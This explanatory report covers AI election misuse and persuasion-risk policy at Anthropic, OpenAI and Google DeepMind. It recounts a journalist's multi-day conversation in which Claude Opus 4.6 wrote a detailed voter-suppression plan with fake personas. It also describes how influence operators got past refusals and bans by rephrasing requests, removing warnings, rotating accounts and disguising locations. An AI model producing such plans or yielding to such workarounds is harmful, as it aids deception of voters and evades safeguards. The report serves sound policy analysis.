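For the 2026 elections, Anthropic tested its models with 600 prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. The legitimate prompts matter because a model could pass a test of only harmful requests by refusing to discuss politics at all. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but about one prompt.

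Both models did worse in simulated conversations in which someone built up an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time. Those scores look high, but a propagandist can keep trying. If a model fails with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

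With a 6% failure rate, someone who tries 20 times has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure may be lower, because a model that refuses a request will often refuse similar ones, or higher, if the person learns from each refusal.

In October 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described a journalist's conversation of nearly 50,000 words with the older Claude Opus 4.6, spread over several days. It began with an alternative history of Iceland and drifted towards modern American elections. Claude eventually produced an 11-page plan to discourage people in Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas from voting in the midterms. The plan called for 135 fake TikTok personas and 3,000 more accounts that would post up to 9,000 comments a day. The publication Transformer got a similar result from a second account.

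Much of the proposed content would have played on real frustration with the cost of living, so a filter that checked only for false statements could have missed it. The fake personas would still have broken Anthropic's rules. Carrying out the plan would also have been much harder than writing it, because it would have meant keeping thousands of accounts active on a platform that was trying to remove them.

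In addition to relying on refusals, Anthropic runs classifiers to flag possible violations and has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse. During the 2024 elections, Anthropic had people review the work of its automated systems, audited how developers were using its models, and worked with Amazon and Google to find misuse by customers who reached Claude through their cloud services. It suspended accounts in extreme cases.

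Anthropic now routinely bans accounts, including 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That figure covers every kind of violation, from fraud to spam, so it does not show how many of those accounts belonged to propagandists.

Anthropic also tries to give voters better information. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* describes a pop-up, added in May 2024, that offered European users a link to the European Parliament's elections site. For the 2026 midterms, Claude showed people who asked about voting a banner for TurboVote, a service run by the nonpartisan group Democracy Works. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to add Democracy Works' official voting information and live results to Claude. With official information, someone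 who asks Claude where to vote is less likely to act on a false rumour that a polling station has closed, but the banner doesn't help people who see the rumour and never ask.

### Election use in 2024 and 2026

Election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across Anthropic's products in 2024 and just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote, according to a summary by Anthropic that Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* reproduces.

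Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives more detailed figures, based on 250,000 conversations from a single week. In the United States, about 5.75% of conversations in the Claude app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. Requests that broke the election rules were rarer, at about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

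One in 50,000 is five conversations in a sample of 250,000, so the estimate is rough. It is also a poor measure of influence operations. An operator in another country who wrote posts for American voters would probably not appear in figures for American conversations. Some of the operations Anthropic has caught used their own software to call Claude, so they would not appear in figures for the app. A share of conversations also gives equal weight to a teenager who asks for one fake quotation and an agency filling dozens of fake news sites.

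Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of American conversations in the app touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting. Anthropic judged that misuse remained rare. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. But those who asked about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing their options or deciding how to vote.

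Voters usually know least about such contests, so a slanted answer could have more influence there than in a presidential race. Banning accounts would not help because nobody would have broken a rule, so the only protection would be Claude's even-handedness.

### The influence-for-hire network of 2025

In April 2025, Anthropic published its first detailed description of an influence operation, a commercial network that sold its services to clients with different political aims. The operator used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X. Claude wrote their comments and decided whether each account should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. Anthropic considered the second use more novel because Claude was directing the accounts as well as writing for them.

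The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator seems to have wanted steady, long-term contact more than sudden fame. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled government campaigns but could not confirm that any government was paying for them. It judged Claude's contribution by the work the model had taken over, and had no measure of whether anyone had changed their mind.

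### Nine operations in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026, describes larger and more sophisticated operations. The company rated most of them on the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to grade how far an operation has spread. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform. The highest categories, up to Six, require broad public attention or an effect on policy.

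| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What Claude did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic, linked to the Wagner mercenary group's influence branch | Wrote pro-Russian radio scripts, posts and staff contracts | Four |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a Turkish technology company | Built tools to profile Malaysian voters and run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
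| Four people supplying Russian state media | Turned source material into articles and broadcast copy | Not rated |
| Staff or agents of three Iranian propaganda institutions | Wrote campaign plans, manuals and disguised state messages | Three |
| One person in Bangladesh who favoured the Awami League party | Mass-produced fake news in Bengali | Three |
| People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Impersonated an activist and profiled people in Iran | Two |
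| An unidentified operator in Kenya | Wrote batches of 50 posts that posed as grassroots opinion | One |
| An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-wrote United Nations testimony and compiled dossiers on critics | Three |

Producing far more text did not bring these operations a larger audience. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them, but Anthropic found little sign that real people were reading them. The Kenyan posts did not spread beyond the operator's network of fake accounts and local influencers.

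Most of the content that reached real audiences went out through media outlets that would have had the same audiences if people had written every word. In the Central African Republic, a local station read the Russian operator's material on air every day, and other news outlets repeated it. A former editor of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles for its Telegram channel and for RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. One Telegram post that matched this material had about 2,000 views.

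The operation linked to the MEK most resembles the conversations researchers have tested. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and chat with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know the account was AI-assisted. The operators also analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

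The Breakout Scale is a poor guide to the harm in that case. It measures how widely content spreads, so an operation that completely deceives 30 people in private will rate low. If the profiles had leaked, people inside Iran could have faced arrest even if no message had persuaded them.

### How Anthropic judged uplift

Anthropic says it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. In the influence cases, it informally judged how much labour Claude saved. It concluded that the people supplying Russian state media produced far more than they could have unaided, and that the Iranian institutions would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office to produce their plans and manuals. In Kenya, the operator had already chosen the messages, and Claude mainly added volume and an appearance of authenticity.

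These are plausible judgements, but nobody ran the same operation without Claude for comparison. They also concern a different ability from the one persuasion experiments measure. The operators mostly needed cheap labour, translation, software and office administration, which a model could provide without being more persuasive than a human writer. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic even had Claude draft job descriptions and help decide which staff to dismiss.

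Claude resisted some requests, and its refusals blocked the crudest ones but did not stop the operations. In the Central African Republic, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to claims from anonymous sources. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as political defamation, and the operator rephrased the requests in blander language. In a Russian operation, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings.

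### What bans leave undone

Bans often come after some of the damage is done. Fabricated claims about Moldova's president circulated before the country's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. Anthropic says the disruptions in its report took place between December 2025 and August 2026, so it seems to have removed the accounts at least two months after the vote. The French agency's sites were publishing near-identical articles by 11 September 2025, so the network probably ran for about three months or more before the ban. Anthropic counts that as an early disruption because the sites had not yet built a real audience.

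People can also return after a ban. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the Iranian operators used foreign phone numbers and software that disguised their location. A propagandist could also use stolen credentials, as a hacker did in one of the report's cybercrime cases, using a company's stolen access key for about three weeks.

A ban by Anthropic does not stop someone from using another company's model. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after being removed. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write image prompts that were probably meant for other AI systems, since Claude does not generate images. Someone could also copy Claude's abilities into another model, which would have much of Claude's skill but which Anthropic could not monitor. The September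 report includes one case that did involve Anthropic's most capable models, a covert, industrial-scale attempt to reproduce a model's abilities in this way.

A threshold would not affect rival models either, but it could require stronger protection against theft and copying once a model became persuasive enough, which the Usage Policy does not do.

Anthropic can still tighten enforcement as its models improve, and it says it builds lessons from each investigation into its detection systems. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, warns that increasingly autonomous AI agents could make deceptive campaigns far cheaper to run. If that happens, a detection system that can handle nine notable operations in eight or nine months may not be able to handle 900 in the same period.

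Anthropic decides what counts as deception, whom to investigate and which cases to publish, and outsiders have little say in these decisions. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Cornell University computer scientist John Thickstun called it uncomfortable that AI companies must make value judgements for a whole society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

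### Why interruption may be enough

Influence operations are easier to interrupt than biological attacks. An operation has to keep producing material, and every request gives Anthropic another chance to notice it. Under Anthropic's criteria, this kind of early warning counts against giving a risk priority. Anthropic may also see an operation earlier than a social media company does, while the operator is choosing targets and writing first drafts. A social media company typically notices an operation only when posts are circulating.

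A persistent attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts, and by the same formula, so does the defender's chance of detection. Suppose an operation needs 200 sessions with Claude, and Anthropic's systems have only a 2% chance of recognising each one. If the operator uses a single account, Anthropic has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of catching the operation at some point, and an even chance of catching it within the first 35 sessions.

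Rotating accounts greatly weakens this defence. If an operator spreads the same 200 sessions over 29 accounts, each account runs about seven and has only about a 13% chance of being caught. The operator would lose about four accounts and keep the rest, unless Anthropic could tell that the accounts belonged together. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns that an operator's accounts share. The Bangladeshi program asked for exactly 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts every time, which is an easy pattern to spot, though a more careful operator would vary the numbers.

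Researchers who track the Wagner group tipped Anthropic off about the operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI tipped it off about the one in Kenya. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection systems or investigations. After banning the accounts, it often passed identifying details to other companies, so an operator who lost access to Claude might also lose social media accounts.

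The published cases only partly support this argument, because Anthropic can describe only the operations it found. Those it missed may have been better hidden or more successful. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases for the report, so the typical operation it catches may achieve even less.

Slow detection also can't stop a fast operation. A false story about a failing bank, or about closed polling stations on the morning of a vote, could do its damage within hours and take only a few sessions with a model to produce. State broadcasters, by contrast, operate openly for years and already have an audience. When Anthropic bans one of their writers, they can assign the work to someone else or use another model.

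## How OpenAI dropped a persuasion category and Google DeepMind added one

Two of Anthropic's closest competitors have written thresholds for persuasion or manipulation, which Anthropic left out of its policy. OpenAI adopted one in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one five months later, while Anthropic still described persuasive ability as insufficiently understood in a footnote to its policy.

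### OpenAI's four risk levels

OpenAI (2023) published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 18 December 2023. The framework tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. The Decoder, a technology news site, said the persuasion category covered the risks of convincing people to change their beliefs or act on them. It also cited a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

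OpenAI rated each model in every category, and the rating limited what the company could do next.

| Rating | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No better than weak writing found online | Release it |
| Medium | About as good as typical human writing | Release it |
| High | Roughly as effective as a leader who can sway a whole country | Develop it further but not release it |
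| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | Stop developing it |

OpenAI based release decisions on the risk rating after safeguards, so it could release a highly persuasive model if refusals and monitoring brought the remaining risk down to medium.

The gap between medium and high was so wide that a model could argue better than any professional canvasser and still fall well short of a national leader. The models that out-persuaded champion debaters in the 2026 experiments, including Claude Opus 4.6, would be in that gap, and OpenAI could not have decided from its definitions whether to release them.

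### What OpenAI's tests measured

In August 2024, OpenAI narrowly rated GPT-4o medium risk for persuasion. OpenAI compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations on political topics with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, although it did better in three of twelve comparisons. Its voice mode was rated low risk. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, audio clips of the model had 78% of the effect of human recordings, and spoken conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person.

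For later models such as o1, OpenAI used tests that were easier to repeat. One drew on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. OpenAI's models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters scored those replies and the ones people had written. OpenAI then calculated how often a randomly chosen reply by the model would outscore a randomly chosen human one:

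Percentile = 100 × (pairings the model wins ÷ all pairings)

GPT-4o and o1 both scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, so each would have won at least four in five pairings. OpenAI regarded scores above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman and kept the rating at medium. In two other tests, one model tried to con another out of money or trick it into saying a secret word.

A company could run these tests before every release, which would have been hard with Anthropic's 2024 experiment. But the tests measured the danger less directly, because raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed rather than whether it had changed their minds, and the victims of the con were language models. A forum score also couldn't establish whether a model had the influence of a national leader, the level of influence in the high rating's description, because a model at the 99th percentile might write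 replies only slightly better than a good forum post.

OpenAI's models kept coming out at medium, so the persuasion category does not appear to have blocked a release.

### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

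The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must now meet all five criteria to be on the list. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own scoring of persuasion, so the last column below is an inference.

| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A believable route from the model to severe harm | Probably passes, since OpenAI had tracked the risk itself |
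| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, since the tests tracked persuasiveness and not harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, since political harm may involve neither |
| Novel | Harm that nobody could do at that scale or cost without frontier AI | Mixed, since propaganda is old but cheap mass conversation is new |
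| Immediate or irreversible | Harm that people feel at once or cannot put right | Mostly fails, since opinion usually shifts slowly and others can answer back |

The severity figures closely resemble those in Anthropic's first definition of catastrophe, from 2023. The final criterion is harder for persuasion to meet than anything in Anthropic's policy. A slow campaign that did enormous damage could fail to meet it because people had time to respond. A stolen election is harder to judge, because the campaign may take months but the result is difficult to undo.

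OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks outside the framework by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, continuing to investigate misuse, including influence operations, and relying on the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. Anthropic handles them in much the same way, though since September 2025 its rules on political campaigning have been looser than those OpenAI described.

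### Severity, measurability or fit

OpenAI's main explanation was that it had other tools for the problem and preferred to use them. It did not say publicly that persuasion was too hard to measure or could never be catastrophic.

The revised framework also created a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could pose severe risks but did not yet meet all five criteria. It included a model's ability to copy itself without human help and to hide what it can do during tests. OpenAI left persuasion off both lists, which suggests that it did not consider persuasion a severe risk that was hard to measure.

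The difficulty of measuring persuasion is therefore the weakest explanation for the removal. OpenAI had already been rating its models on persuasion, however imperfectly, and could have placed it among the risks that needed better tests. More likely, OpenAI doubted that persuasion would cause harm on the scale the new framework required, or thought usage rules suited the problem better. The two reasons support each other, because investigators have time to find a harm that builds slowly.

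Anthropic had also left persuasion off the secondary list in its 2025 policy but, unlike OpenAI, gave a lack of understanding as its reason.

Removing the category ended the requirement that OpenAI rate a model's persuasiveness before releasing it and withhold any model rated high. Usage rules restrict customers but do not require OpenAI to assess how persuasive a new model is, and investigators can find misuse only after it happens.

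### Criticism of the removal

Fortune (2025) collected reactions to the new framework. Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, thought OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach" and might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for OpenAI's own usage rules. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on technology and the media, objected that persuasion could be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments.

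Radsch's objection shows a weakness in a threshold for mass casualties. A chatbot that persuades a few hundred vulnerable people to harm themselves would do terrible damage without causing close to thousands of deaths. But that is also a reason to handle such cases outside a catastrophic risk framework, provided the other system works well, because a developer that waited for a model to endanger whole countries would act far too late for those people.

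One safety researcher, who spoke to Fortune anonymously, thought it reasonable for OpenAI to deal with disinformation through its terms of service, since manipulation was hard to assess before release and more ambiguous than helping someone build a weapon. That argument depends on how well a company enforces its terms. Anthropic's published cases suggest that enforcement can stop many influence operations, though often only after months of activity.

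Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. Such training can make a model considerably more persuasive. Adler was still pleased that OpenAI had updated the document. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz discussed the change to persuasion first, under the heading "Persuaded to Not Worry About It", and warned that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

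### What Google's threshold requires

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025. Version 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines a "critical capability level" as a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if this would likely result in additional harm "at severe scale".

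"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so harm that human propagandists would have done anyway does not count. Google does not define "severe" in the framework. If an investment chatbot talked 50,000 people into losing £2,000 each, the total loss of £100 million would be far below the figure OpenAI uses, but readers could not tell from Google's text whether it was severe. Google also does not list the high-stakes contexts or state how large a change in belief would be substantial.

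Google's threshold is narrower still because it refers to interactions with the model. The French advertising agency that Anthropic caught used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with articles. Readers of those sites never interacted with Claude, so the threshold, read literally, would not cover the operation even if it had persuaded millions of people. The operators linked to the MEK come much closer to meeting it, because they used Claude to chat with a real activist's contacts. The threshold fits the conversations that researchers have tested better than it fits most of the influence operations Anthropic has found.

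Google describes the level as exploratory and open to substantial change, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is still new. Anthropic had given much the same reason for having no threshold at all. Even if Google's first definition is poor, having one commits the company to test for the ability and gives critics something to improve. But a vague threshold can mislead people if they take "not reached" to mean that a model is safe.

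### How Google tests its models

When Google introduced the threshold, it told Axios that it had developed new tests involving human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind published the first detailed results that November in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

Google distinguishes process harm, the wrong of getting around someone's ability to reason, from outcome harms such as lost money, injury or a weakened democracy. The framework covers only outcome harms, so Google decides whether a model has reached the threshold mainly by how effectively it can manipulate people and gives less weight to its tendency to do so.

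The efficacy study had 610 participants in the UK. 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them of a position and could use manipulative tactics. The other 189 read cards with common arguments for or against the position. Researchers measured people's opinions before and after, and recorded whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both did better than the cards on most measures. Google found no statistically significant difference between the two models and said the results did not come near its alert threshold, which is set somewhat below the critical level for manipulation. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

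The study was too small to rule out a moderate improvement between models. If the 421 people were split evenly, about 210 talked to each model. When roughly half of each group changes sides, the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant is about ten percentage points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 210 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 210) ≈ 0.096

Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have been five points better than its predecessor without the study detecting the difference. This matters less for a model far below the threshold, as Google says this one was. But Google did not publish the number that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to it.

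Google also measured how often its models used manipulative tactics, partly by having a chatbot play a user trying to make a decision. Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when it was instructed to persuade and when it was only supposed to help. Google found no evidence that this made the model more effective and promised to keep monitoring the behavior. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

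An independent test of Gemini's willingness to persuade was less reassuring. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, checks whether models agree to argue for conspiracy theories and plainly harmful acts. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tried to persuade in about a quarter of the harmful cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 later did so in almost none, while Gemini 3 Pro got worse.

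Google, the only one of the three companies with a manipulation threshold, thus had the model most willing to attempt harmful persuasion. This result measures attempts rather than success, so it does not contradict Google's. It does show that the threshold does little to constrain a model's behaviour until the model becomes extremely effective at manipulation. OpenAI and Anthropic made their progress without such a threshold, presumably through training.

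Google DeepMind (2026) has since tied its larger study of 10,101 people to the same threshold. That study found differences between countries, which is a reason to be cautious about the results from the 610 British participants.

Google has continued to test for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to the subject. About 11 of them concern whether the model has reached the critical level, more than the equivalent parts on weapons and cyberattacks combined. But the chapter on testing Google's safeguards against misuse covers only cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Google probably did not find that Gemini 4 Argon had reached the critical level for manipulation, since that finding would have required evidence about safeguards against manipulation too.

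### What happens when a model reaches the level

When a model passes the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model reaches that level, Google has to develop safeguards, which may include training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts, verifying users and paying people to find weaknesses. It must then test the safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to approve the safety case before Google releases the model to outsiders.

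Google also said in its Gemini 3 Pro report that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, it would label the model accordingly and take precautions. Anthropic was in a similar position in September 2026, when it called Mythos 5.1's score on its influence campaign test inconclusive. Under Google's approach, the same uncertainty in Google's own tests would have been grounds for additional safeguards.

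These commitments are mostly procedural. Google must test a new frontier model before its first release and write a safety case if the model reaches the level. It does not have to meet a fixed standard, such as blocking a certain share of manipulative requests. Google decides when the risk is acceptable, and it may consider whether rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. The requirements for deployment safeguards do not apply when only Google's staff use the model.

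Google can also change how it measures a risk. In 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Google then revised its method to focus more on expected real-world harm. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold under the new method, although Google kept its precautions in place. The revision may well have been an improvement, but without a public number for manipulation, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a future model stayed below the threshold because it was less dangerous or because Google had changed the calculation.

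### Changes in 2026

Google kept the manipulation threshold when it revised the framework on 17 April 2026. The wording in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is almost identical, and the level is still exploratory. Google DeepMind still listed this version as the latest in late July.

The main change for manipulation was that Google recommended stronger security against theft for models at this level. It raised the recommendation from "security level 2" to "2+", which adds protection against dishonest employees and well-funded criminal groups. This may include background checks and round-the-clock teams that look for intruders. Google made the same change for weapons and cyberattacks, so the change did not reflect a new concern about manipulation in particular. Google may still accept weaker security if it judges that adequate.

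Google also introduced "tracked capability levels", lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It created one for weapons of mass destruction and another for models that can evade oversight, but none for manipulation. The omission matters because the most plausible harms from manipulation, such as a large fraud or a distorted regional election, may never meet Google's definition of severe. A lower threshold would have been a natural way to cover them. Google says it may add more tracked levels later.

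*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the lower thresholds and stronger security but criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. The reviewer notes that Google does not explain the difference between significant and severe harm from weapons, or say who can block a release. Both criticisms apply at least as strongly to manipulation, where there is even less agreement about what counts as harm.

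OpenAI does not appear to have returned persuasion to its tracked categories. By the time of the GovAI review, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a separate framework for their legal duties, while Google had kept everything in one document. European guidance lists harmful manipulation among the risks developers should assess, so a company that leaves it out of its voluntary policy may still have to address it elsewhere.

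### The same facts, different decisions

Google and OpenAI disagree less about manipulation than their decisions suggest. Google explains its choice of security level by saying that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself, so very costly security is not justified. For the same reasons, persuasion fails OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible. Google used these reasons to decide how much protection a persuasive model needs, while OpenAI wrote a rule that could exclude the risk altogether.

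Anthropic's criteria allow it to leave persuasion out, as OpenAI did, or include it, as Google DeepMind did. Anthropic gives lower priority to threats that are likely to come with early warning, but it doesn't require every threat it covers to be sudden. It could have adopted an exploratory threshold like Google DeepMind's with modest safeguards, especially after February 2026, when crossing a threshold no longer committed it to pausing.

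Such a threshold would not have covered most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. To cover them, Anthropic would have needed a threshold for running campaigns, with some measure of how much a model adds to what a small team could do without it.

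## Why harmful manipulation appears in Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic's capability levels for running influence campaigns are in its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), which describes how it meets its legal duties, rather than in its Responsible Scaling Policy. European regulation is the most likely reason. Anthropic has signed a European code of practice that treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, while the Californian law that prompted it to publish the FCF covers manipulation only in unusual cases.

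Anthropic has not explained why it added harmful manipulation to its compliance framework. This account therefore relies on dates and wording, which suggest that a legal duty led Anthropic to grade its models for manipulation while its own priorities stayed the same.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause very large-scale harm. They can show that they meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the final text of 10 July 2025, lists democracy and the rule of law among the things the Code aims to protect. Anthropic announced that month that it intended to sign, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as a signatory as of December 2025.

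METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has turned the Code into a sample framework for developers to adapt. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a developer always assesses four "systemic risks": cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. METR describes harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

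Because it includes the word "enabling", the definition covers people who use a model as a tool, as the propagandists in Anthropic's misuse reports did. A campaign aimed at a single finance minister could also qualify. The definition is less clear about honest persuasion. "Distortion" suggests something unfair, but a company would still have to decide whether a truthful but one-sided chatbot that reached millions of voters was distorting their beliefs.

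In METR's summary, a risk is systemic if a developer could reasonably foresee it doing widespread damage to people's health, security or basic rights, or to society as a whole. A stolen election harms rights and society even if nobody dies, so it fits this description much more easily than Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophe.

Suppose a developer worries that a foreign government will use its model to hold private conversations with voters. Under the Code, the developer would first write this up as a risk scenario. It would gather evidence from outside its own model, such as persuasion experiments and records of past campaigns, and then test the model itself. Next it would work out how such a campaign could lead to harm and estimate the risk. It would then decide whether to go ahead by comparing that estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. Before putting the model on the European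 market, it would report all this to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, and it would keep monitoring the risk after release.

Anthropic already had safeguards such as usage rules, refusal tests and investigators. The Code also requires a signatory to decide whether the risk of manipulation is acceptable before it proceeds, which no version of the RSP has required.

The decision is still largely the company's own, because signatories write their own criteria. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe particular risk levels or the safeguards for each. The public may see little of the reasoning, since signatories send full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only "as necessary".

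When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it was preparing to assess manipulation for European regulators, while a footnote in the RSP still described persuasive ability as too poorly understood for a commitment. Anthropic didn't mention manipulation in the announcement. It singled out weapons, and said that the industry was still developing good ways to assess the Code's risks and that "different risks require different methodologies".

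The two positions are compatible. In 2025, crossing an RSP threshold could have forced Anthropic to withhold a model, whereas under the Code, a company can assess a risk with imperfect methods and judge the result itself. But signing the Code weakened the footnote's argument, because Anthropic evidently thought it understood manipulation well enough to promise an assessment, and it could have made the same modest promise in the RSP.

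### Why California's law mostly leaves manipulation out

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, summarises the law, a catastrophic risk is the possibility that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in economic damage. The harm must also come about in one of these ways:

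- AI helps someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- An AI system causes a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- An AI system evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's figures are far lower than the examples in Anthropic's first definition of catastrophe, and manipulation could reach them. A disinformation campaign that persuaded parents to refuse a measles vaccine could cause more than 50 deaths, and a bank run set off by fake eyewitness accounts could easily cost more than $1 billion. Neither case involves a weapon, so neither would count under the law if people directed the AI system throughout.

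Some manipulation could meet the definition. Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, tricked 50,000 people into handing over $25,000 each. The loss would be $1.25 billion, and theft on that scale is a serious crime, so the case could qualify. It would not qualify if a gang closely supervised the agent, even though the victims would lose just as much. A model that persuaded its developer's staff to give it more freedom could qualify as evading control if the consequences were severe enough. The RSP's threshold for misaligned AI covers much the same behavior.

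The difference between Europe and California extends to other American bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that all the American bills it examined cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and that most also cover loss of control. The EU adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

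### How manipulation entered the framework

Anthropic published the first version of the FCF on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, Anthropic said the document covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control. That list closely follows the routes to harm in SB 53. Anthropic didn't mention manipulation, although it said the FCF would also serve "other regulatory requirements".

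Manipulation first appears in the framework's second version, dated 2 March 2026. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies change their safety frameworks, reproduces the changelog. Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk levels across "all four systemic risk categories" to fit its evolving threat models and capability assessments, and that it had introduced "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation." It gave no separate reason for the new tiers.

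The entry could mean that Anthropic added manipulation to the document in March, or that the first version already named it as a fourth category without defining any levels. In the second case, the December announcement would have left manipulation out because the announcement was about a Californian law. The phrase "all four" makes the second reading slightly more likely. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic withdrew the earlier versions from the site that hosts the FCF. As Zhu points out, this means readers can't verify Anthropic's own account of what it changed.

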